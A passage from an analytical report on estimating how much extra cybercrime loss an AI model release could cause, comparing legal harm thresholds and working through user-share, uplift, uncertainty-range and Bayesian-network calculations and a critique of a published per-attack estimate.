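The estimate adds up a year of crimes by many unconnected offenders, while most of these thresholds concern a single event. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, an attack on a small business does about $815,000 of damage. About 1,200 extra attacks would add $1 billion in a year, but each would be less than a thousandth of the size that the state laws require. A gang that picks the victims and directs the model also provides human oversight. For both reasons, nearly all the harm in such an estimate falls outside the legal definition, even if the total is very large.

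California's legislators considered broader wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood in July 2025, when it covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under that draft, one gang's year-long campaign might have counted even though people were in charge of it. By September the bill had the narrower wording that became law. Legislators had faced a similar choice with SB 1047, and a later version of that bill explicitly counted a series of cyberattacks as well as a single one. Even the broader wording would probably not have allowed the crimes of unrelated gangs to be added together.

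The argument for comparing the yearly total with a threshold anyway is that a thousand companies that lose $1 million each lose as much as one company that loses $1 billion, and small companies may find it harder to recover. If a threshold applies only to single incidents, a model could add tens of billions of dollars to fraud losses without crossing it. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, GovAI's summary of the study by Lukosiute and colleagues, makes this point about company policies, which typically focus on discrete events although cybercrime does its damage through many small ones. Meta's threshold for automated scams is an exception.

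GovAI also suggests that European rules may be broader. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess and reduce, and this could include using AI to scale up many smaller attacks. That reading is plausible for ransomware but hard to justify for romance scams and fake investments, which make up much more of the reported losses, because they rely on persuasion rather than sophisticated cyberattacks.

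However, there are good reasons to treat a catastrophe differently from ordinary crime. Societies already deal with ordinary crime through police, insurance, bank refunds and security updates, and they can strengthen these over the year as losses rise. An attack that shuts down a power grid leaves no time for this. Lawmakers also chose $1 billion to mark an exceptionally bad event. That sum is a fraction of one percent of yearly cybercrime losses, so if it were used as a yearly limit, even ordinary software could exceed it.

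The second objection is a stronger argument against the $1 billion figure than against comparing a yearly total with a threshold. The comparison makes sense, but it needs a threshold meant for yearly totals, which should probably be well above $1 billion for worldwide losses. An analyst who uses the figure from SB 53 should state that the result doesn't show whether a release would pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

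An analyst who does want to address the legal definition can adapt the formula. Let R be the number of billion-dollar incidents expected in a year. If users of the model would cause a share s of them, and the model would make those incidents more frequent by a proportion u, then:

added incidents per year = R × s × u

With invented values of one incident every two years (R = 0.5), a share of 25% (s = 0.25) and an uplift of 20% (u = 0.2), the release adds 0.025 incidents a year, or about a 2.5% chance of an extra one. But under the state laws, a model only has to contribute materially to an incident, even if the incident might have happened without it. If the model contributes to every incident its users cause, the relevant number is R × s × (1 + u), or 0.15 a year, six times as high. R itself is very uncertain because there are so few such incidents to count. People directed the past incidents,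 so those incidents are also a poor guide to attacks that a model might carry out without oversight.

### Choosing what to compare

A threshold can apply to expected harm or to the probability of exceeding a limit, and the two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of adding $200 million in harm and a 5% chance of adding $30 billion. The expected harm is $1.69 billion, which exceeds a $1 billion threshold. But a rule that prohibits only releases more likely than not to add over $1 billion would allow this one. Google DeepMind uses expected harm. The state laws use probability but don't specify a number, and "foreseeable and material" could mean 1% or 30%. Stelling and colleagues recommend stating both a probability and a severity, which seems right for cybercrime because a few extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected harm.

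The threshold and the losses should also cover the same places. SB 53's definition doesn't restrict where the damage occurs, so worldwide losses seem to count. A government that wants to limit harm to its own residents needs national figures for both. Comparing worldwide losses with a limit meant for the United States would make the release look about four times as harmful as it should, assuming that losses are proportional to economic output.

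Another choice is whether to count all the harm done with a model or only what it adds to existing tools. Amazon's policy takes the second, marginal approach and covers only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The early draft of SB 1047 also covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. SB 53 has an exclusion that is only partly marginal. It applies to information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same answers.

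Jackson and colleagues worry that comparing each model with earlier AI makes growing harm seem normal, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against competitors could lower their standards together. Both are examples of the problem of small additions, so the baseline for u should depend on what the threshold limits. It should be the next best tool if the threshold limits the harm from one release, and either the tools available at a fixed earlier date or no AI at all if the threshold limits the combined effect of AI.

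T can be a sum of money or a percentage rise in cybercrime. A percentage is much easier to apply if there are no new entrants. The added harm divided by L is then s × u, so the analyst doesn't need L, the input whose published values differ most. However, the permitted harm grows with crime. A limit of 10% of the losses reported to the FBI would have allowed $1.66 billion of added harm in 2024 and $2.09 billion in 2025. With a fixed sum, a tool with the same proportional effect can be acceptable one year and unacceptable the next because crime has grown.

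Some companies have set thresholds as percentages or multiples of something narrower. In a 2023 draft policy, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. It later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Like Magic's tenfold cut in costs, the measure is closer to u than to T, because it doesn't depend on how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they do.

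### The break-even product

Once T and L are in place, the analyst can work out what s and u would have to be before estimating either of them. Setting the added harm equal to T and solving for the product gives:

s × u = (T − E) ÷ L

If the analyst leaves out new entrants, E is zero and the break-even product is T ÷ L.

GovAI calculates that a rise of about 20% in yearly cybercrime losses, which it puts at $500 billion, would add $100 billion, the level at which some companies' policies call for more safeguards. It calls this increase relatively modest and says it could come from making existing attacks more efficient, without any qualitatively new ability. The 20% figure depends on the $500 billion estimate. GovAI's range for yearly losses is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the required rise would be 100% at the low end and 10% at the high end. GovAI also says that these policies mostly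 concern discrete events, whereas the $100 billion is a yearly total.

The break-even product can be used to work out how much a single model would have to help offenders to cause a 20% rise in harm. If its users were responsible for a quarter of all losses, the high value suggested earlier for the user share, they would have to do 80% more harm than they could with their next best tool. If the user share were 5%, they would have to do five times as much harm as they could with that tool. A release with that effect on cybercrime as a whole would be extraordinary. A 20% rise is easier to imagine as the combined effect of many models, open and closed, over several years.

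Working in this order makes it harder to adjust the inputs to suit a conclusion. Someone who estimates s and u first can adjust each slightly and turn an alarming result into a reassuring one, or the reverse. Once the break-even product is known, they have to explain why that particular number is or isn't plausible. This order can also save work, because more precise values of s and u won't change the answer if the product is far above or below anything the evidence could support. If the product is within the plausible range, the decision depends on those values, and the analyst can look for better evidence on them.

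Leaving out E, the harm done by newcomers to crime, makes the break-even product too high. If newcomers would do enough harm to reach T by themselves, the true break-even product is zero, and a release could cross the threshold without helping existing offenders at all. It is therefore worth calculating the product again with a pessimistic value for E.

### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues want to replace yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities. At present, a model just below a company's threshold counts as safe and one just above it counts as dangerous, although the evidence for the two may be nearly identical. They also think companies concentrate too much on spectacular new abilities. Meta, for example, has a threshold for automated break-ins to a fully patched company network, but by improving common attacks, AI could do a great deal of damage before reaching that threshold.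 Some policies also leave unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert user, which can completely change a test's result.

The proposed tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states and arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its states, which depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, software recalculates the others.

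A very small network might have two variables that influence whether the added harm exceeds T. In this example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that large fraud groups adopt the model and a 30% chance that it removes a major bottleneck.

| Large groups adopt the model | It removes a major bottleneck | Chance that added harm exceeds T |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
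| No | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 1% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an overall chance of about 8% that the harm exceeds T. If a test then shows that the model removes the bottleneck, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the chance rises to 20%. A regulator that tolerates a 10% chance would have allowed the release before the test and opposed it afterwards. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If the harm later turned out to exceed T, the probability that large groups had adopted the model would rise from 20% to 63%.

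The two variables roughly correspond to s and u. A fuller network could include an arrow from the second to the first, since a model that removes a bottleneck would probably attract more criminals. An analyst who picks s and u separately can easily miss this connection. Jackson and colleagues sketch a larger example for phishing, whose factors include how realistic and personalised the messages are, how many an attacker can send, and how well AI-based filters stop them.

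The main weakness is where the numbers come from. Where data are scarce, the researchers would use experts' estimates and treat each one as equivalent to a certain number of observations, with a higher number for a more confident expert. They concede that experts often disagree about these threats and that industry reports may exaggerate some of them, such as phishing, to sell products. Many practical networks also reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Nobody has a set of past cases in which a model crossed an intolerable threshold, so it is hard to check whether a network's probabilities are right. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar objection to risk thresholds in general. It considers them the most direct measure but difficult to apply reliably.

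The proposal does not set a value for T or for the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide both, and they expect researchers to begin with small networks that answer narrow questions. The outside testers of Kimi K3 had 11 days before the planned release of its weights. That is enough time to update an existing network with new test results, but probably not to design even a small one and question experts about every probability in it.

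## A simple estimate worked through, and the assumptions that decide it

In this illustrative example, offenders who would use a new open model cause 10% of losses (s = 10%) and would do 20% more harm with it than with their next best tool (u = 20%). Both values are assumptions, and nobody has measured either. The threshold is $1 billion a year, an amount taken from the state laws. Those laws apply it to single incidents, so it is only a convenient yearly limit here.

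### The same assumptions with two loss figures

In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints with losses of $16.6 billion. If users of the model account for 10% of the complaints as well as 10% of the losses, then:

859,532 × 10% ≈ 86,000 facilitated attacks

86,000 × 20% ≈ 17,000 added attacks

$16.6 billion × 10% × 20% = $332 million of added losses

The added losses are about a third of the threshold.

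An opponent of the release could quote the 86,000 and a supporter the 17,000, both from the same assumptions. Both numbers count complaints, and about 70% of complaints involve no loss, so only about 5,000 of the 17,000 would cost the victim money. The 17,000 also depends on the assumption that the model only increases the number of attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the number of offenders, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per attack all contributed to the rise in harm, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. If the model raised the number of attacks and the average loss per attack by about 9.5% each, the added losses would still be $332 million, but with only about 8,200 added attacks.

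The table repeats the calculation with the FBI's total for 2025 and with GovAI's worldwide estimate. The last row shows how much more harm users would have to do for the total to reach $1 billion if they cause 10% of losses.

| | US reported losses, 2024 | US reported losses, 2025 | World | World without defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss (L) | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | $500 billion | $400 billion |
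| Added harm | $332 million | $418 million | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Break-even product (s × u) for $1 billion | 6.0% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Uplift needed if s is 10% | 60% | 48% | 2% | 2.5% |

The 2025 complaints would give about 101,000 facilitated attacks and 20,000 added ones. The American break-even product fell by a fifth in a year because reported losses rose.

The example's estimated harm is below the threshold when based on American complaints and ten times the threshold when based on the worldwide figure. Both results are valid, but the first leaves out unreported losses. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's total as a lower bound and warn that a threshold calibrated to it would substantially understate the harm. For 2025, the added harm in the United States reaches $1 billion if true losses are at least 2.4 times reported losses. With a multiplier of 4, which GovAI's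 surveys roughly support, it is about $1.7 billion.

The worldwide result is less alarming than it looks, because $1 billion is a very strict threshold for the whole world. In a March 2026 update to their study, Lukosiute and colleagues showed that a 2% rise in cybercrime would add $10 billion and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion. The product of s and u in the example is exactly 2%, so the result would be borderline under a $10 billion threshold.

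### Replacing single values with ranges

A single value for each input gives no idea how likely the harm is to exceed the threshold. For that, the analyst needs a range for each input and a way to combine them. The ranges here are 90% intervals, meaning that the analyst sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above:

- L: $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is GovAI's interval
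- s: 1% to 30%
- u: 5% to 100%

The calculation treats each input as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that must be positive and that an analyst could easily overestimate or underestimate by a factor of three. The calculation also assumes, for now, that the inputs are independent, so learning one would tell the analyst nothing about the others. These assumptions make the calculation easy, because multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and the sum of independent quantities that follow bell curves also follows one.

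Two formulas turn an interval into a distribution:

median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the standard deviation of the input's logarithm, which measures how uncertain the input is. The 3.29 is twice 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. Squaring σ gives the variance.

| Input | Low | Median | High | σ | Variance (σ²) | Share of total variance |
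|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $100 billion | $316 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.70 | 0.49 | 20.5% |
| s | 1% | 5.5% | 30% | 1.03 | 1.07 | 44.8% |
| u | 5% | 22.4% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 34.7% |
| Added harm | $0.3 billion | $3.9 billion | $49 billion | 1.55 | 2.39 | 100% |

The last row comes from the other three:

1. The medians multiply: $316 billion × 5.5% × 22.4% ≈ $3.9 billion.
2. The variances add up to 2.39, and the square root of that is 1.55.
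3. The ends of the 90% interval are the median divided and multiplied by e^(1.645 × 1.55), which is about 12.7. This gives $0.3 billion and $49 billion.
4. The mean, or expected harm, is the median times e^(2.39 ÷ 2), or about $13 billion.
5. The threshold of $1 billion is ln(3.9) ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.88 standard deviations below the median. About 81% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the chance of exceeding $1 billion is about 81%.

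The chance of exceeding $10 billion is about 27%, and for $100 billion it is about 2%.

The median is well below the $10 billion from the single values, mainly because the middle of the range for s is 5.5% rather than 10%. The median for L is also lower than the single value. Lukosiute and colleagues give $500 billion as their best estimate, but their interval is a judgement with no stated distribution, and a lognormal curve fitted to it has a median of $316 billion. They also give a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion in their outline, and don't explain how it relates to the interval. The choice of value for L doesn't change the conclusion much. If L were exactly $500 billion, the median would be $6.1 billion and the chance of exceeding $1 billion would be 91%.

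Multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together is a common mistake. It gives $50 million to $300 billion, which is far too wide for a 90% interval because all three inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end. The chance of a result above $300 billion is only about 0.2%.

Because the mean is so far above the median, the result can depend on whether the rule limits expected harm or the probability that harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of $5 billion, for example, the release would fail a limit on expected harm because the mean is $13 billion, but the chance of exceeding the threshold is only about 43%. About 46% of the mean comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, so it depends heavily on the top ends of the intervals, for which there is the least evidence.

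Applying the same ranges for s and u to reported American losses of $20.9 billion gives a median added harm of about $256 million, but a 16% chance that the harm exceeds $1 billion. Multiplying the losses by 4 to account for unreported crime raises that chance to about 51%.

### What the lognormal curve rules out

Lognormal curves have no upper limit, so this one gives a 0.25% chance that s is above 100%, which is impossible. Capping s at 100% lowers the mean by only about 1%. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by using curves with fixed upper and lower limits, which they combine by repeated random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation). An analyst can run this kind of simulation in a spreadsheet, and has to if the calculation adds terms as well as multiplying them.

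A bigger problem is at the low end. A lognormal quantity can never be zero, so the calculation assumes that the model is certain to help its users at least a little more than their next best tool. That may be false, for instance if a rival releases an equally good model at the same time. If there is a 30% chance that u is zero, and the range above applies otherwise, the chance of exceeding $1 billion drops from 81% to 57% and the mean falls to about $9 billion. Allowing some chance of zero seems a more realistic way to express doubt about u than stretching its range downwards.

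### Which input matters most

The variance shares measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. They are about 45% for the user share (s), 35% for uplift (u) and 20% for the baseline loss (L). They depend only on the ratio of the top of each input's range to the bottom, which is 30 for s, 20 for u and 10 for L. Each share is proportional to the square of the logarithm of that ratio.

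Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for deciding where more research would help most. With these ranges, the top of the 90% interval for added harm is about 160 times the bottom. Knowing L exactly would reduce that ratio to about 93, while knowing s exactly would reduce it to 44. Another careful study of worldwide losses would therefore help less than even moderately good evidence on which offenders use open models, though no single finding would make the estimate precise.

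The ranking depends on the ranges the analyst chose. If the range for s were 2% to 15%, its median would still be 5.5% and the median added harm would still be $3.9 billion. But s would account for only 22% of the variance, the least of the three inputs, and uplift would account for the most, at 49%. An analyst who is overconfident about an input and gives it too narrow a range can therefore make it look unimportant.

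There is some evidence that the range for u should be wider for very capable models. The human experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts or the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the hypothetical AI could solve harder tasks. If the top of the range for u were 300% instead of 100%, uplift would account for half of the variance.

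The low share for L also assumes that the analyst has already decided to estimate worldwide losses. In the first example, switching from reported American losses to GovAI's estimate changed the result by a factor of 30. Variance shares don't include the effect of that kind of choice, because it changes what the analyst is estimating.

### When users and uplift rise together

The user share probably rises with uplift, since a more helpful model should attract more offenders. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which doesn't measure how the number of offenders depends on the chance of success.

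The relationship could also go the other way. A cheap and simple model might attract many unskilled offenders who gain little from it, while the few who could gain a lot already have access to something better.

The next table shows the effect of a moderate correlation between the logarithms of s and u. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means they always rise together.

| | Correlation −0.5 | Independent | Correlation +0.5 |
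|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 90% interval | $0.5–28 billion | $0.3–49 billion | $0.2–78 billion |
| Mean | $8 billion | $13 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| Chance of exceeding $10 billion | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| Chance of exceeding $100 billion | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

A positive correlation raises the mean by more than half but slightly lowers the chance of exceeding $1 billion, because it spreads the outcomes further in both directions from a median that is already above $1 billion. Assuming independence would halve the estimated chance of a $100 billion outcome but hardly change the estimated chance of exceeding $1 billion.

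### When one average hides the costly attacks

The example also assumes that the model's users commit the same mix of crimes as other cybercriminals. This matters because a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

With the FBI's 2025 figures, the roughly 20,000 added complaints in the example would add $418 million in losses. If they were all about investment fraud, the losses would be $2.4 billion, which is above the threshold. If they had the same mix of crimes as the complaints that mention AI, the losses would be about $806 million. Investment fraud makes up 19% of those complaints but 71% of their losses, according to the FBI. Only 16 of them concern ransomware, with no recorded losses, so this mix is probably of little use for estimating the harm from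 a model that is good at hacking.

It is therefore safer to calculate the added harm separately for each type of crime. A rough worldwide version could use $200 billion of losses for individuals, with s and u both at 3%, and $200 billion for businesses, with s at 10% and u at 20%:

$200 billion × 3% × 3% = $0.18 billion

$200 billion × 10% × 20% = $4 billion

Almost all of the $4.2 billion comes from businesses. Applying the average s (6.5%) and the average u (11.5%) to the whole $400 billion would give only $3 billion, because uplift is highest where use is most common.

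Even this version leaves out attacks so rare that a typical year has none. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers in 2017. If a release raised the yearly chance of such an event by one percentage point, it would add $100 million to expected yearly harm. This increase would not appear in the loss figures in 99 years out of 100.

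Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when extreme events cause much of the harm, because their ranges describe uncertainty about an average. They advise modelling such events separately. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists two reports from July 2026 that do this, one on AI-enabled computer worms and one on attacks on the American power grid. The grid report covers a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any past cyberattack on a grid.

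### Adding new entrants

All the calculations so far set new-entrant harm, E, to zero. According to Commey, nobody has measured how many attackers would act only because a model is easy to get, or how much harm they would do. The example can still show how much E might matter.

Suppose the release leads 5,000 people who would otherwise commit no cybercrime to start targeting Americans, and each causes $120,000 of reported losses a year. That is about six complaints each at the FBI's average loss. With the 2025 figures:

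existing offenders: $20.9 billion × 10% × 20% = $418 million

new entrants: 5,000 × $120,000 = $600 million

total: $1.018 billion

The total is now just above the threshold, and newcomers cause most of it. The break-even product falls from 4.8% to 1.9%, because the total now reaches $1 billion if existing offenders add only $400 million.

But $120,000 is a lot for a beginner. Many of the AI-assisted schemes researchers have found on criminal forums bring in only a few hundred dollars a week. At $300 a week each, 5,000 newcomers would cause $78 million of losses, and it would take about 37,000 to pass the threshold. The result depends on whether the model only attracts beginners or also makes them competent.

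In the worldwide calculation with ranges, E also needs a range. One possible 90% interval is $100 million (5,000 newcomers who each cause $20,000 of losses) to $10 billion (100,000 who each cause $100,000). If E is lognormal and independent of the other inputs, it raises the mean from about $13 billion to $15 billion, a small change given the uncertainty. But the chance of exceeding $1 billion rises substantially, from 81% to about 95%, because newcomers can push the total over the threshold even when existing offenders gain little. Leaving out E is therefore most misleading when the threshold or the estimate for existing offenders is low.

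### A checklist for someone else's estimate

- **Scope.** Check that the losses and the threshold cover the same country, period and types of crime, and that the threshold applies to a yearly total.
- **Losses.** Find out whether L includes only reported losses, and whether it includes defence spending. If the estimate uses reported losses and stays below the threshold, multiply them by 4 and see whether it still does.
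- **Users.** Look for evidence that s is a share of losses, not of offenders or attacks.
- **Uplift.** Check that the estimate for a single release compares the model with the next best tool, not with no AI.
- **Attacks.** Don't accept a count of facilitated attacks as a measure of added harm.
- **Newcomers.** If the estimate never mentions new entrants, work out how many it would take to change the conclusion.
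- **Ranges.** Check whether the estimate allows for the possibility that the model adds nothing, and whether its author considered that s and u might rise together. Be suspicious of an interval that comes from multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends.
- **Rare events.** See whether the estimate treats very large attacks separately or hides them in an average.
- **Break-even.** Divide the threshold by L and compare the result with the author's own ranges for s and u. If the break-even product lies well inside those ranges, the author's choice of central values has decided the answer.

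## Published estimates examined step by step

No published estimate appears to start from an assumed share of offenders who would use the strongest open model, though researchers have approached the question in other ways. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of a powerful open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users who depend on ready-made tools to organisations with the resources of a model developer. They don't estimate the size of any group, but they point out that the groups affect one another, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

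Two other studies estimate harm in monetary terms. Anterola and colleagues cover cybercrime as a whole, while Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cover one rare and very destructive kind of attack.

### Ten kinds of attack that add up to $500 billion

Anterola and colleagues start from the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimated for worldwide cybercrime. They divide it among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals who attack in bulk up to states. For each kind they set a yearly number of attempts (N), a success rate and a loss per success, which multiply to give its part of the $500 billion. The harm that a model adds is then:

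added harm = q × N × success rate with AI × loss per success

Here q is the number of extra attempts the model leads to, divided by the number offenders already make. The team worked this out for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, assuming anyone could use it through a public API.

| Kind of attack | Baseline loss ($ billion) | Extra attempts (q) | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm ($ billion) |
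|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing and account takeover | 80 | 20% | 10% | 12% | 19.20 |
| Common malware | 40 | 15% | 10% | 12% | 7.20 |
| Business email compromise and similar deception | 85 | 15% | 17% | 20% | 15.00 |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | 55 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 8.25 |
| Ransomware against large companies | 100 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 12.00 |
| Data theft and extortion at large companies | 50 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 6.00 |
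| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended organisations | 25 | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.18 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 18 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Strategic attacks on a national scale | 12 | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Total | 500 | | | | 67.90 |

The success rates in the last four rows fall because the team expects the model to draw beginners into the hardest attacks, where most of them would fail.

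For phishing, the other inputs are 80 million attempts a year and $10,000 per success. For ransomware against large companies, they are 50,000 attempts and $4 million:

20% × 80 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

10% × 50,000 × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion

Both results match the published ones, and so do the other eight. Altogether the model would lead to about 19 million extra attempts a year, of which about 2.4 million would succeed. Phishing accounts for 83% of the extra attempts but only 28% of the harm.

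The calculation is simpler than it looks. The baseline loss in each row is also N times a success rate times the loss per success, so the number of attempts and the loss per success cancel out:

added harm = baseline loss × q × (success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI)

For phishing, that is $80 billion × 20% × 1.2, which is $19.2 billion again. The result therefore depends on how the team divided the $500 billion, on the ratio of the two success rates and on q. In the six rows that matter, the ratio is between about 1.2 and 1.5. The values of q range from 10% to 20% and are not based on measurements. Halving all of them would halve the total.

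These figures are also quite high. A q of 20% means that total phishing attempts rise by a fifth. If users of the model made 10% of today's attempts, they would have to triple their attempts to produce that rise, assuming nobody new took up phishing. The total of $67.9 billion is 13.6% of the baseline, almost seven times the 2% obtained by multiplying a user share of 10% by an uplift of 20%. Newcomers may account for part of the difference. Because q already includes them, adding new-entrant harm (E) to these figures would count them twice.

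### Rows fitted to the total

Anterola and colleagues say they chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so if one row grows, another has to shrink. The total is therefore not evidence for the figure in any single row. The team describes the large role of phishing and other common crimes as a modelling choice.

The fit also fixes only the product of three inputs in each row, so very different inputs can give the same baseline loss. If criminals made 500,000 ransomware attempts a year against large companies instead of 50,000, and 5% succeeded instead of 50%, the baseline loss would still be $100 billion. But if the attempts added by the AI model still succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm in that row would be $120 billion instead of $12 billion. The team gives no source for the 50% success rate.

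The two ransomware rows are based on 125,000 successful attacks a year, which is hard to reconcile with other data. Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. If 30% of victims paid, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes for small businesses, the average payment would be about $22,000. The median payment in the US Treasury's records for 2024 was about seven times as much. Unless most payments go uncounted, the attack count in the two rows is probably several times too high.

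Investment fraud has no row, although it caused 41% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The row for business email compromise includes other kinds of deception, but its average loss of $250,000 suggests that the team had companies in mind. Money that individuals lose to fake investments must therefore be counted in the other rows, with values of q that the team chose for different crimes.

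### Two figures for one success rate

The 60% success rate in the two large-company rows comes from an AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. An earlier AISI report put the rate at three in ten, and using that figure would lower the total from $67.9 billion to $58.9 billion. The testers always gave the model the same way into the network, so the 60% doesn't account for the chance that a real attacker never gets in.

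Elsewhere in the paper, Anterola and colleagues estimate the success rate for the same kind of attack by multiplying the chances of success at seven steps, from breaking in to the final damage:

60% × 50% × 70% × 65% × 90% × 85% × 80% ≈ 8.4%

The team acknowledges that the two estimates of the same quantity differ about sevenfold and leaves this as an open question. It took the probabilities for the steps from a scenario about ransomware against small businesses in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The simulated attack is a different crime. The attacker takes over a whole company network, and the hardest steps are moving between machines and getting the data out. When the team varied the probabilities for those two steps, the 8.4% figure moved only between about 5% and 12%.

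Part of the gap arises because the borrowed chances for breaking in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network match the earlier study's values for offenders without AI. Using that study's values for an AI that solves both of its benchmarks raises the product from 8.4% to about 16%. The 8.4% should probably be compared with the 50% that the harm table uses for attacks without AI, which is about six times as high. For ransomware against smaller companies, the steps similarly multiply to 3.7%, while the harm table uses 20% without AI.

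Replacing 60% with 8.4% reduces the total by less than a quarter, from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion. The team calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, would add about $55.9 billion, and that a model that failed every time would add about $49.9 billion. The totals differ this little because almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from the first four rows, which the team kept the same for all three models.

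Most of the estimate therefore reflects AI in general rather than Mythos Preview in particular. The difference between models is more relevant to marginal risk. It is $12 billion between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and $18 billion between Mythos Preview and a model that never completes the attack. Even these differences rest on the assumption that a better score in the simulation raises the success rate of real attacks by the same proportion.

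### Existing offenders who get better at it

The table counts only new attempts. In it, offenders' existing phishing attempts still succeed 10% of the time, while the extra ones, some of them by beginners, succeed 12% of the time. This seems implausible, because a model that makes beginners more successful than experienced criminals should help experienced criminals too.

Anterola and colleagues define the higher rates as applying only to the extra attempts, so the sums are consistent. But their general formula, which subtracts harm without AI from harm with AI, would also allow existing attempts to improve. If every existing attempt in the first six rows succeeded at the higher rate, the extra losses would be:

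| Kind of attack | Baseline loss | Rise in success rate | Extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 10% to 12% | $16 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 10% to 12% | $8 billion |
| Business email compromise | $85 billion | 17% to 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | $55 billion | 20% to 30% | $27.5 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | $100 billion | 50% to 60% | $20 billion |
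| Data theft, large companies | $50 billion | 50% to 60% | $10 billion |
| Total | $410 billion | | $96.5 billion |

This is more than the whole published estimate. If only a tenth of the existing attempts improved, the extra losses would be $9.65 billion and the total would rise to about $77.5 billion.

The missing part is what the user share (s) and uplift (u) describe. Dividing $96.5 billion by $410 billion gives an average uplift of about 24% from higher success rates alone. The tenth of attempts serves as s, assuming that users and non-users cause the same average loss per attempt. An analyst could derive a value of u from the published table in this way, subject to the doubts about its success rates, but would still have to find s elsewhere.

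### Doubling the total for open weights

To get from a public interface to other ways of releasing a model, the team multiplies the added harm in each row by a number that depends on how easily each tier of attacker could still use it:

| Way of releasing the model | Multiplier | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
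| Interface for vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The doubling for open weights has no source. Anterola and colleagues call all the multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting assumptions. They give reasons why the multiplier for open weights should be above 1, such as the freedom to copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. They also give a formula that splits each multiplier into parts, including who gets access and how often misuse goes undetected, but they don't give the values of those parts that would produce a 2.

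A multiplier of 2 for every tier is also implausible. For vetted customers, the team varies the multiplier 90-fold, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer much more easily than an amateur can. Open weights should also help some attackers more than others. An amateur writing phishing emails can already get most of what he needs from a public interface, while a ransomware gang may value a model that no provider can monitor. If the multiplier were 1 for phishing, common malware and business email compromise, and 2 for everything else, the total for open weights would be about $94 billion.

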